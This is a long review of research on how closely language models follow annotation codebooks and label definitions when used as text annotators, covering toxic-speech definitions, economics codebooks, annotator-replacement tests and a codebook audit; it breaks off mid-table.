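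Mishra and colleagues also tested neutral label names in the version where the swapped definitions conflicted with the original examples. Mistral-7B's score on CCC rose from 0.221 to 0.480, so the words "protest" and "rally" had caused much of the problem. On BFRS it rose only from 0.370 to 0.400, presumably because the examples still conflicted with the definitions.

The swapped-label test is a good measure of how strongly a label's name influences a model when the definition conflicts with it, but it is less informative about real codebooks, where the definition usually matches the name on most texts and differs on borderline ones. A model might accept these smaller differences more readily because they don't look like errors, or it might miss them.

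### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a generic-label or swapped-label test of a full codebook on a 2026 frontier model. The closest experiments suggest that such models would do much better than Mistral-7B.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 short questions that each gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the instruction did change their answers.

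Following one redefined word in a short question is much easier than applying twelve long entries to a news report. Wu and Xiao also tested models on questions about real commercial contracts, and supplying the contract's own definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some answers counted as errors may have been correct, since a model wrote the answer key and two other models both agreed with the key on only 13 of the 20 contract questions they checked.

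In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a swapped-label test. Like Wang and colleagues, they reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, and checked whether the models' grades still meant the same thing. They also subtracted the disagreement between two identical runs to allow for random variation.

Reversing the scale reduced GPT-5.4's agreement by only about 4 percentage points on a set of summaries with five grades, but by 15.5 points on a different test with ten grades. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, lost 16.9 and 33.3 points on the same two tests. The losses may be larger with a political codebook, because the word "riot" has a much stronger meaning than the number 5.

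## Rival definitions of toxic speech

People define toxic speech in incompatible ways, and several of these definitions come with datasets of human labels. Researchers can therefore give a model a definition that is wrong for a dataset but still plausible. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) did this with nine models and also tested how far the right definition corrects a model's mistakes.

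### One insult under five definitions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), the same researchers' plain-language account of the work, uses the message "you are awful at this" as an example. The last column below applies five of their definitions to that message.

| Source of the definition | What it covers | "You are awful at this" |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | Hatred or insults aimed at a group because of race, religion, gender or a similar attribute; other insults and profanity are excluded | Not hate speech |
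| OLID | Profanity, insults and threats, whoever the target is | Offensive |
| GameTox | Five kinds of message, including insults to another player that have nothing to do with identity | Toxic |
| CONDA (gaming) | Open or veiled toxicity in a game, including personal attacks and sarcasm | Toxic |
| Jigsaw | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion | Probably toxic |

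A sixth definition, for comments on Fox News articles, covers language that threatens or demeans people because of their identity, so it would also exclude the message. Casanova and colleagues class the two hate-speech definitions as narrow, OLID and GameTox as medium, and CONDA and Jigsaw as broad. A broader definition doesn't always cover everything a narrower one does. For example, CONDA's exempts undirected frustration such as "damn!", which OLID's would presumably count as profanity.

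All of these except CONDA belong to the study's five main datasets. Each model labelled 1,000 random texts from each dataset. The models range from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and none is newer than January 2025.

The baseline prompt named the category but gave no definition or examples. Casanova and colleagues call this zero-shot, but "name-only" is clearer because Halterman and Keith's zero-shot prompts contained a whole codebook. Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. A further set supplied a definition from another source.

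### Comparing the model's own account with the definition

Before looking at the effect of definitions, Casanova and colleagues measured how close each model's existing concept was to each dataset's definition. They asked the model to describe in its own words what counts as, say, toxic. They then used six encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to compare this description with the dataset's definition. The result is definition-specific familiarity, or DSF:

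DSF = (1/6) Σₖ cos(Eₖ(a), Eₖ(d))

Here a is the model's account, d is the dataset's definition, and Eₖ is one of the encoders. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts diverge in meaning.

Across 54 pairs of model and dataset (the nine models with the five main datasets and one extra), DSF had a correlation of 0.74 with name-only accuracy. Much of this correlation comes from differences between datasets. Jigsaw had the lowest average DSF, 0.46, and the lowest accuracy, 71%, while Twitter Hate had 0.80 and 90%. But Jigsaw's definition is a single sentence, which may resemble a long explanation less closely regardless of the model's concept of toxicity. Its comments could also be harder to label for unrelated reasons.

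A partial correlation removes these differences. In effect, it subtracts each dataset's average from the scores before correlating them. A model with 92% accuracy on a dataset where the average is 90%, and 72% on one where the average is 70%, gets +2 both times. DSF is adjusted in the same way. Models with above-average DSF on a dataset also tend to have above-average accuracy on it, with a partial correlation of 0.41. Squaring this gives about 0.17, so DSF statistically accounts for about a sixth of the remaining differences in accuracy.

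The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.62. The standard formula assumes that the 54 pairs are independent, but they come from only nine models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The correlation doesn't show that a closer concept causes better labels. Subtracting dataset averages doesn't remove differences between models, and a more capable model may both write a better description of toxicity and label texts more accurately. The partial correlation was no weaker, at 0.53, when the prompt contained the definition and four examples. If a matching concept helped mainly by making up for a missing definition, supplying the definition should have reduced its advantage. Perhaps the models kept using their own concepts, or perhaps DSF partly measures general ability. As Casanova and colleagues acknowledge, a causal claim would need an experiment that changed a model's concept and held everything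 else fixed.

The researchers tested whether models do well on texts they have memorised. They gave the models the first 40% of each text and measured how closely the continuation matched the original. Three measures of similarity had slightly negative partial correlations with accuracy. Memorisation of the texts is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though a model could still have seen a dataset's definition in training.

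### Errors that survive better instructions

Adding the dataset's own definition raised mean accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. This small gain conceals a larger number of changes, because the definition altered 11.3% of the labels. He and colleagues' 15 categories made it impossible to work out how many changes were improvements, but here there are only two labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one:

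corrected + spoiled = 11.3

corrected − spoiled = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7

In every 100 texts, the definition therefore corrected about 6.5 labels and made about 4.8 correct ones wrong. It corrected 33% of the labels that had been wrong and reversed 6% of those that had been right, so it was more than five times as likely to change a wrong label as a right one. Some of that difference is expected, because models are usually less certain about texts they get wrong.

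Casanova and colleagues' headline figure is that added instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of name-only errors. This is an average over several prompts that, according to their description of the method, include five mismatched definitions, so it does not purely measure the effect of better instructions. Including those definitions probably makes little difference, since the right definition alone corrected about 33%.

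The models stated their confidence in each label on a scale from 0 to 100. Further prompting corrected 51.8% of the errors they made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90.

Prompting the models repeatedly did not help much either. In a separate test, Casanova and colleagues showed six of the models their earlier answers, gave them examples and then the definition, and finally asked them to reconsider. The share of errors corrected rose from 7.5% to 16.3% and then 18.7%. Even the final figure is well below the rate for fresh prompts, possibly because a model that can see its previous answer tends to repeat it.

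Errors were easier to correct on two tasks about irony and subjective language than on toxicity. Four examples corrected 45.0% of errors on these two tasks and raised mean accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%, while the definitions raised it only to 68.5%. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that labelled examples usually improve accuracy more than a codebook does.

### How many of the errors were errors?

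All these figures assume that the reference labels are right. If a human annotator mislabelled a text and the model labelled it correctly, the model's answer counts as an error, even though a model that follows the definition should keep that answer.

Even a modest number of wrong reference labels would substantially change the correction rate. In 100 texts there are about 19.7 name-only errors, of which prompting corrects about 6.9, or 35%. Suppose five of the reference labels are wrong and the models were right about all five. That leaves 14.7 real errors, and if all the corrections were among these, the correction rate would be 47%. With ten wrong reference labels, it would be 71%. The high-confidence errors are the most doubtful, because a model's confident disagreement with a reference label may mean that the annotator made a mistake.

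Other research suggests that disagreement on this scale is possible. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), five people with a background in language research applied three written criteria for harmful content to 200 texts. Pairs of annotators agreed 70%, 71% and 83% of the time on the three criteria. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult texts, so ordinary data would probably produce less disagreement.

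Casanova and colleagues repeated their error analysis on a version of the Jigsaw data designed to reduce bias in labels for comments about identity groups. Prompting corrected between 25% and 38% of each model's errors. That well-known bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but ordinary labeling mistakes and borderline cases still might. To find out, people would have to recheck the persistent errors against the definition. Until they do, 34.8% is better read as a lower estimate of the share of genuine errors that prompting can correct.

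Some texts also lack the information needed to label them. The lowest-confidence errors were mostly on fragments of gaming chat such as "noob" and "bot", whose meaning depends on what the players had said before.

### Another dataset's definition

The mismatched definitions test adherence more directly, because a model that follows them should change its answers in a predictable direction. The table gives averages for all nine models. "Labels changed" is relative to the name-only prompt, and the next column shows the change each definition caused, in percentage points, in the share of texts labelled toxic, hateful or offensive.

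| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed | Shift in positive labels | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | Reference point | 88.1% |
| Fox News (narrow) | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Twitter Hate (narrow) | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| GameTox (medium) | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| OLID (medium) | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
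| Jigsaw (broad) | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| CONDA (broad) | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The narrow definitions lowered the share of positive labels by 7 to 12 points, and the broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. The models evidently used the content of the definitions, since confusion alone would not have produced shifts that match the definitions' breadth so well.

But the shifts were smaller than full adherence would require, most clearly on GameTox. With the name-only prompt, the six models that Casanova and colleagues treat as their core group agreed with GameTox's labels 90.2% of the time. With the Twitter Hate definition, which explicitly excludes insults that do not target an identity group, they still agreed 85.0% of the time. About 42.5% of GameTox messages are toxic. If the sample had a similar proportion, the models still labelled at least 65% of the toxic messages as toxic,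 even if every disagreement was a toxic message they missed. Unless most of the toxic messages attacked an identity group, which seems unlikely in gaming chat, the models were still flagging ordinary insults like "you are awful at this".

The prompt may have encouraged the models to depart from the definition. Its answer line used the dataset's word, so the models apparently read a definition of hate speech and then had to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". A careful person could reasonably decide that an insult was toxic even if it did not meet the supplied definition of hate speech. The results therefore show that the models partly followed the definition, but they do not establish how much of the shortfall was due to the models themselves.

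Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, avoided this problem by asking only whether to remove or allow a post. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B 500 tweets from the Twitter Hate dataset, first without a policy and then with one of two policies. The permissive policy removed only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, and the restrictive one removed anything that might be offensive. They measured how often a model allowed tweets it had originally removed when given the permissive policy, and how often it removed tweets it had originally allowed when given the restrictive one. These rates ranged from 48% to 73%.

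That range understates adherence, because some of the original decisions were also correct under the new policy. A dehumanising tweet should stay removed even under permissive rules. The tweets that human annotators had called offensive but not hateful are a fairer test, since the permissive policy would allow most of them. Llama reversed 67% of its removals in this group and Mistral reversed 82%. Models given swapped labels followed their instructions far less often, though choosing between two answers, as Llama and Mistral did here, is much easier. When the models kept their original decision, they usually gave it a high probability, averaging between 63% and 95%.

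An earlier study, *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), also found that models were influenced by both the definition they were given and their own knowledge. They flagged more attacks on individuals when the definition covered such attacks, but the study concluded that they relied more on their own knowledge.

### Confidence in a wrong definition

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the definition they were given. It averaged 87.0% with the name alone, 88.1% with the right definition, and between 85% and 91% with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure because, they argue, a model should be less certain when its instructions conflict with its training.

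This criticism seems too strong. Someone who applies a narrow definition of hate speech to gaming chat can be completely certain that "you are awful at this" falls outside it. The prompt didn't include the separate question of whether the definition was right for the project. Casanova and colleagues come close to this view in their discussion when they describe the confidence as conditional on the instructions. A model that followed every definition perfectly might well output the same confidence each time. Confidence was highest under one of the narrow definitions, which makes sense if a narrow definition leaves many texts obviously outside the category.

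A researcher who pasted the wrong definition into a prompt would see nothing unusual in the models' confidence scores. The scores were also too high in general, since the models were correct about 80% of the time.

### Why the wrong definition sometimes scored better

In the table above, accuracy is slightly higher with the Fox News definition than with the datasets' own definitions, 82.6% against 82.0%. The comparison is unfair because the Fox News average covers only datasets where that definition is mismatched, which leaves out Fox News itself, one of the harder datasets. On the other four datasets, the six core models' name-only accuracy averaged about 81.5%, and the Fox News definition raised it only to about 81.8%.

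*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tested many definitions on the same texts. It used three small models and three hate-speech datasets, for nine pairs in total. In the first round, which compared ten definitions, the dataset's own definition was the best in only two pairs, and in five it scored lower than giving the model no definition. Llama-3's macro F1 on one dataset fell from 0.85 to 0.77 when the model received that dataset's definition.

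A wrong definition can produce higher accuracy than the right one for several reasons. One is that the two may be similar. On the Fox News comments, the Twitter Hate definition raised the core models' accuracy from 72.3% to 78.4%. Both definitions concern attacks on identity, but the Twitter version is clearer that other insults don't count.

A wrong definition can also raise accuracy by correcting a bias in the model. Jigsaw's annotators called fewer than 10% of comments toxic. If a model flags too many, a stricter definition will remove many false alarms, and accuracy will rise even if the model now misses some comments that are toxic by Jigsaw's standard. OLID's definition raised accuracy on Jigsaw from 70.5% to 77.4%. If the sample had Jigsaw's usual proportions, a model that never answered "toxic" would have scored about 90%, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model had the right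 concept of toxicity.

The wording of a definition also matters. Melis and colleagues wrote a basic definition with the same conceptual elements as one dataset's own, but Llama-3 scored 0.71 with theirs and 0.74 with the original. Mistral mislabelled 35% of harmless texts that resemble hate speech when it had no definition, and 23% when it had one with the caveat that some offensive content is not hate speech. However, its error rate on disguised hate speech rose from about 20% to 29%. That definition seems to have made the model less likely to label any text hateful.

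Finally, annotators may not have followed the published definition. If so, a model that applies the definition faithfully will produce labels that differ from theirs, and a different definition may more accurately describe how they labeled.

Newer models have the same mixed results. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested six configurations of models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and one model trained for moderation. They compared each model's labels on four datasets with and without the dataset's definition. Of the 28 comparisons, eight showed significant gains, eight showed significant losses, and 12 were inconclusive. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of the labels. In one case it changed 21%, correcting 7% and making 14% wrong. Paschalides and colleagues point out that a label can follow the definition and still conflict with the dataset,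 so a loss does not necessarily mean that the model failed to follow the definition.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, citing a spread in accuracy of 17 points across definitions and 5 across models. But the 17 points are the gap between the best and worst mismatched definitions on Fox News, while the 5 points are an average. On GameTox, the same gap was only 6 points. Definitions can have a large effect, but this comparison exaggerates how much more they matter than the choice of model.

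### Rival criteria and more recent models

Paschalides and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Sol to sort posts from HateXplain into hate speech, offensive language and normal speech. It classified 42% of the posts that annotators had called offensive as hate speech, although its prompt contained definitions. The model's concept of hate speech may be too broad, or it may have been applying a different definition from the annotators', because HateXplain's exact definition was uncertain and the researchers had borrowed the one from Twitter Hate.

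Zhang and colleagues' moderation experiment better shows whether models follow guidelines because it compares their answers to the same text under different criteria. One criterion is whether the author intends harm, and another is whether the text contains instructions or details that someone could imitate. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the first criterion but safe under the second, since it contains no method. Llama-3.1-70B labeled it unsafe under both.

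When these two criteria required different answers for a text, the researchers gave credit only if a model got both right. GPT-5.2 got both right for 17% to 53% of these texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7% to 47%. A model that gave the same answer under both criteria would score zero. The failures include both ordinary mistakes under one criterion and cases where the model ignored the difference between the criteria.

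The correct answers in this test came from GPT-4.1, which rated each text on six features, and from fixed rules that turned the ratings into labels. People also labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority label matched 84% of the time for intention and 98% for imitable detail. That sample contained many texts on which the two criteria conflict, so faulty labels probably explain some of the failures but not most of them.

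## Human codebooks used unchanged as prompts for 2026 models

Most researchers who use a model as an annotator have a codebook that people have already worked with, and they want to know whether they can paste it into a prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, make the strongest case that they can. They tested three codebooks from experimental economics on models released in early 2026. They advise writing instructions as one would for human annotators and spending less time on prompt-writing techniques.

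### A familiar concept and a technical one

The texts are messages that players sent during economic experiments. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The other two grade the level of strategic reasoning in a message, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices.

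A promise is an everyday idea, but the levels come from a technical theory called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average about 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Someone told only to rate strategic thinking from 0 to 3 could not know that picking 33 counts as level 1.

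Çelebi and Penczynski tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. They made about 703,000 calls in two weeks, covering 1,182 combinations of model, task and prompt. They scored the models on 1,494 statements from the public goods game, 493 messages from the voting game and 851 from the coordination games. Two human annotators had agreed on the label for each statement or message.

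### Filtering, splitting and shortening the codebooks

The codebooks were written for laboratory annotators, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 delete the greetings, payment details, software instructions and deadline warnings. The model kept the rest word for word, except that it turned instructions addressed to participants into third-person descriptions. This step was unnecessary for GPT 5.4, which did about as well with the raw codebook.

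They then divided each codebook by hand into classification instructions, a description of the experiment and, for the strategic levels, an account of the theory. They kept the worked examples separate so they could include or omit them. They also had a model shorten the description and the theory to roughly half and then roughly a quarter of the original length, allowing it only to delete text. For the voting game, the theory went from 735 words to 374 and then 158. The classification instructions had two versions, the full text and a single sentence such as "Classify the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2, or 3".

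### What each part contributed

The table shows the percentage of correct labels with three prompts: the single sentence, the full text without examples, and the full text with its worked examples.

| Model | Promises | Levels, voting game | Levels, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 / 74.2 / 88.2 | 47.4 / 81.3 / 84.0 | 49.6 / 81.0 / 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 / 64.3 / 72.0 | 52.5 / 70.2 / 78.3 | 53.1 / 68.9 / 70.7 |
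| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 / 66.2 / 86.7 | 50.1 / 83.0 / 83.6 | 43.6 / 74.6 / 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 / 63.3 / 78.5 | 53.1 / 70.8 / 82.8 | 38.8 / 64.4 / 68.2 |

In the paper's results, GPT 5.4 reached 82–88% agreement with human annotators using the codebooks, while the other three models reached 68–87%. The paper's headline claim incorrectly gives GPT 5.4's range for all four models.

For strategic levels, the full text raised every model's accuracy by at least 15 points, and GPT 5.4's by more than 30. For promises it made little difference, and the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.2%. Çelebi and Penczynski calculated that the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy on promises, and that the classification instructions accounted for 58% in the voting game.

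The theory and the description of the experiment mattered mainly when the classification instructions were a single sentence. In that case, the theory alone helped a good deal. The description alone did little or even lowered accuracy, but it helped when added to the theory. With the full classification instructions, the theory and the description helped the two larger models only slightly. In the voting game, the two smaller models did best with the full classification instructions and little or none of the codebook's background material.

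This table shows the effects of the worked examples and the reasoning setting on GPT 5.4's results. The first number in each cell is for the single sentence and the second is for the full text.

| Added to the prompt | Promises | Levels, voting game | Levels, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2 / 74.2 | 47.4 / 81.3 | 49.6 / 81.0 |
| Worked examples | 89.8 / 88.2 | 84.8 / 84.0 | 70.0 / 81.7 |
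| High reasoning effort | 82.7 / 73.0 | 35.9 / 82.5 | 69.3 / 81.0 |

One sentence and the examples did as well as the entire codebook on promises and in the voting game. The coordination games were the only case where the written text added anything to the examples, about 12 points. The number of examples may explain this, because the promise codebook has 21 and the coordination codebook has five for six levels. Mishra and colleagues also found that examples contributed most to performance, but they chose the examples most similar to each text. Here the examples were the same for every message, so the model could not copy the label of a near-duplicate.

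### Formatting, wording and reasoning effort

Much published advice on prompts concerns headings, bullet points and expert personas. Çelebi and Penczynski compared four other formats with their standard one on every task and model. Accuracy changed significantly in only two of 48 comparisons with the full text, and in 12 with the single sentence. Half of those 12 were for the smallest Qwen model, and the changes were in no consistent direction.

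Telling the model it was an expert never made a significant difference by itself when the prompt contained the full text. A sentence naming the type of game raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 3 points in each of three comparisons, but that sentence adds information about the task. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point when there were no examples. Making the codebook longer had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, whether or not the extra words were relevant.

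These results show stable accuracy, but He and colleagues found that a fifth of labels could change while accuracy barely moved. McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski used, can miss such changes too. It compares b, the number of texts that only the first prompt gets right, with c, the number that only the second gets right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a new format made 80 correct labels in the coordination games wrong and corrected 80 others, χ² would be 0, even though at least 160 of the 851 labels had changed. The test suits Çelebi and Penczynski's purpose because models' labels vary a little between identical runs, and this variation should mostly cancel out. But they also suggest that researchers can tell a prompt is detailed enough if the labels stay consistent when they reword it. To check that, researchers would have to count the changed labels.

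More reasoning did not make up for missing instructions. In the voting game, high reasoning effort lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47.4% to 35.9% when the prompt contained only the single sentence. The model may have been reasoning from a different definition of strategic thinking, which would move its answers further from the codebook's levels. With the full text, reasoning did not significantly change GPT 5.4's accuracy on any task, but it still raised the other three models' accuracy on promises by 6 to 10 points.

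### How much of this is adherence

The gains on strategic levels are good evidence that the models used the text. The labels were numbers, which have little everyday meaning for a model to rely on instead, so the task was close to a generic-label test. The standard prompt also gave the model a persona, such as a behavioural economist with expertise in level-k reasoning. The single-sentence version therefore probably named the theory already, but that was not enough to produce the gains.

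A model could have applied the codebook's rules, or it could have recognised from them which theory the researchers meant and relied on what it had learned about that theory in training. Çelebi and Penczynski argue that level-k reasoning is unlikely to be common in training data, but it has a substantial academic literature, and a 735-word explanation makes the topic unmistakable. The study altered no definitions, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require changing the codebook to depart from the theory, perhaps by numbering the levels from 1 or moving the boundary between two of them, and checking whether the labels followed.

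The results for promises are less reassuring. With the single sentence, GPT 5.4 disagreed with both annotators on 27% of the statements, so its concept of a promise evidently differed from theirs. The written rules hardly reduced this, while the examples cut it to about 10%. When the model reasoned at length, adding the written rules lowered its accuracy from 82.7% to 73.0%, so the rules did affect its labels. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model misunderstood the rules or lost accuracy by applying them more literally than the annotators had.

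Scoring only the messages on which both annotators agreed also makes the task easier. Before anyone resolved their disagreements, the two annotators of the promise data had a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.48. This implies that they disagreed on about 26% of the messages if promises made up half of them, or about 17% if promises made up a fifth. Leaving these messages out is reasonable when there is no agreed answer, but many of them are presumably the borderline cases that a codebook's detailed rules are meant to settle. Leaving them out also means that GPT 5.4's 88% can't be compared with human agreement, which is 100% on the remaining messages by construction.

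Çelebi and Penczynski describe their material as a best case. Their codebooks rest on formal theories, and players in an experiment discuss a narrow set of choices in a small vocabulary. Many codebooks elsewhere in social science have short, overlapping definitions and are closer to the single-sentence prompt in their study. Their advice to include the whole codebook, and above all its examples, seems sound for a researcher with a detailed codebook and a large model.

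### Small models and codebooks on public debates

More ordinary codebooks had already worked fairly well as prompts. *Just Read the Codebook!* (Ruckdeschel, 2025) used codebooks for labeling arguments about the minimum wage, nuclear energy and marijuana, and one for headlines about gun violence. A text could have several labels. The three models were small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card. The table gives F1 scores with the label names alone and with the codebook.

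| Topic | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Marijuana | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.62 |
| Gun violence | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.45 |

Gemma, the largest model, improved on all four topics. On the three debates, it scored as well or nearly as well with the codebook alone as it did at its best with one or two examples per category and no codebook. The marijuana gains are doubtful because the prompt without the codebook, as printed in the paper's appendix, introduced the task as a debate about nuclear energy.

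Llama got worse on two topics. With the marijuana codebook, it assigned an average of 4.6 labels per sentence, up from 3.0. Part of the increase comes from the scoring program, which counted every label that appeared in an answer, even when Llama explained that the label did not apply.

Llama also scored much higher with a short version of the gun violence codebook (0.58) than with the long one (0.47). Mistral apparently did better with the short version too, though its reported F1 of 0.47 does not match its reported precision and recall, which imply about 0.57. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues had written the short version for 2023 models in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024). In their experiment, adding definitions to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on the gun violence headlines from 53% to 68%, but Google's PaLM 2 gave a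 valid answer less than 1% of the time when the prompt included definitions.

Ruckdeschel's codebooks contain rules that would test whether a model follows them, such as the nuclear energy codebook's rule that deaths from explosions belong under accidents and security, not health effects. But Ruckdeschel reports no separate scores for the texts these rules apply to. One of Gemma's errors suggests that it sometimes matched words in the codebook but ignored the condition attached to them. It gave the label PRICES to a sentence saying that the cost of living had jumped and the minimum wage had barely helped. The codebook lists living costs under that label, but only as a consequence of the minimum wage. Ruckdeschel also left out all texts that no label fit, so the models never had to decide whether a text fell outside every category.

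### A statistical test for replacing annotators

Neither study sets a standard for when a model's labels are good enough to replace a person's, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator each agree with the others.

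Let ρ_f be the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats the annotator if the data support

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

at the usual level of statistical significance. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are trained students and 0.2 when they are experts.

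Suppose a student and a model label 100 posts. The model agrees better with the other annotators on 10 posts, the student does on 15, and they tie on 75. The model does at least as well as the student on 85% of posts (ρ_f = 0.85), and the student does at least as well as the model on 90% (ρ_h = 0.90), so the student is slightly better. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. The test allows a shortfall of 0.15, so the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.15) / 0.05 = −2. If the model really fell short by the full 0.15, a result this favourable to it would occur only about 2% of the time. The model therefore wins this comparison, subject to a correction for testing several annotators. It passes overall if it beats at least half of them.

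Calderon and colleagues tested whether six models from 2024 could stand in for human annotators on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The prompts followed the datasets' annotation guidelines where possible. The researchers did not vary those guidelines to see whether the labels changed, since that was not their question.

A model can pass the test without applying the guideline. In one dataset, annotators rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B gave similarly lopsided ratings and passed, while stronger models that used the top score about 30% of the time did far worse. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test for such cases. They also prove that, for categories, the ideal model is one that always gives the majority label, regardless of how it arrives at that label.

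Several of the same researchers have since published a version that doesn't require the same people to label every text. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw three human labels for each text, replace one with the model's, and check that agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 pairs of model and dataset passed, and the result depended mainly on the dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

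Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators. If three annotators had skimmed the BFRS codebook and labelled every violent clash with the police a riot, a model that did the same would pass easily. A model that applied the codebook's exclusion would disagree with all three annotators on those reports, and would fail if there were enough of them.

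## When the written codebook is at fault

When a model disagrees with the human labels, the model or the annotators may have made a mistake. The codebook may also be at fault, if its rules are unclear or leave out conventions that the annotators followed. Tai and Li devised an audit to tell these causes apart before a project labels its full collection of texts.

### Five steps and four verdicts

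The audit needs two sets of texts with human labels, a development set for finding problems and a held-out set for checking the repairs.

1. **Screen the categories.** The model labels the development texts. Researchers pick out the category with the lowest F1, if it is clearly below the next lowest, and the category with the largest gap between precision and recall, if that gap is clearly not zero.
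2. **Locate the errors.** They check which categories the model confuses with the ones they picked.
3. **Find the source.** They read five to ten texts from each common confusion next to the codebook and reach one of the verdicts below.
4. **Revise.** They rewrite only the entries with a repairable defect, one at a time.
5. **Evaluate.** They test each version on the held-out texts, and don't use the results to change the wording again.

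| Verdict | What the researchers find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | A clear rule supports the human label, and the model broke it | Improve the model or the prompt |
| Faulty reference label | A clear rule supports the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels | Recheck the labels and leave the codebook alone |
| Repairable codebook defect | The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the existing definition shows how to fix them | Rewrite the entry |
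| Missing substantive rule | The codebook gives no basis for deciding | Consult an expert, because a new rule would change the concept |

In Halterman and Keith's study, Mistral-7B labeled student aid as welfare. This would be a model error because the codebook excludes education from that category. Tai and Li rewrite a codebook entry only if the same flaw appears in most of the texts they read.

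They also estimate how many held-out texts a project needs. If a revision corrects d labels in a category and introduces no new errors, the improvement is roughly √d standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the improvement must be about 2.8 standard errors, so d must be about 2.8² ≈ 8. If a flaw affects 8% of a category's texts, the project therefore needs about 100 held-out texts from that category, or more if the revision also introduces some errors.

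### Unexplained deaths in Pakistan

Tai and Li first audited the BFRS codebook with Llama-3.3-70B. The weakest category was OTHER, with an F1 of 0.40 on the development reports. Of the 50 reports that human annotators had put there, the model labelled 21 correctly and called 15 assassinations. Tai and Li traced the errors to two entries:

| Entry | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| OTHER | Covers events that are hard to categorise or don't fit "the other categories", with five of these listed | Covers only events that fall outside every other category, or reports that reveal too little about the attacker and the target |
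| ASSASSINATION | Applies to a body with bullet wounds or other marks of violence or torture | Applies to such a body only if the report shows that someone singled the victim out; unexplained cases go to OTHER |

They then gave both versions to a second model, Gemma-4-31B. These are the F1 scores on 1,045 held-out reports, before and after both revisions:

| Category | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
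|---|---|---|
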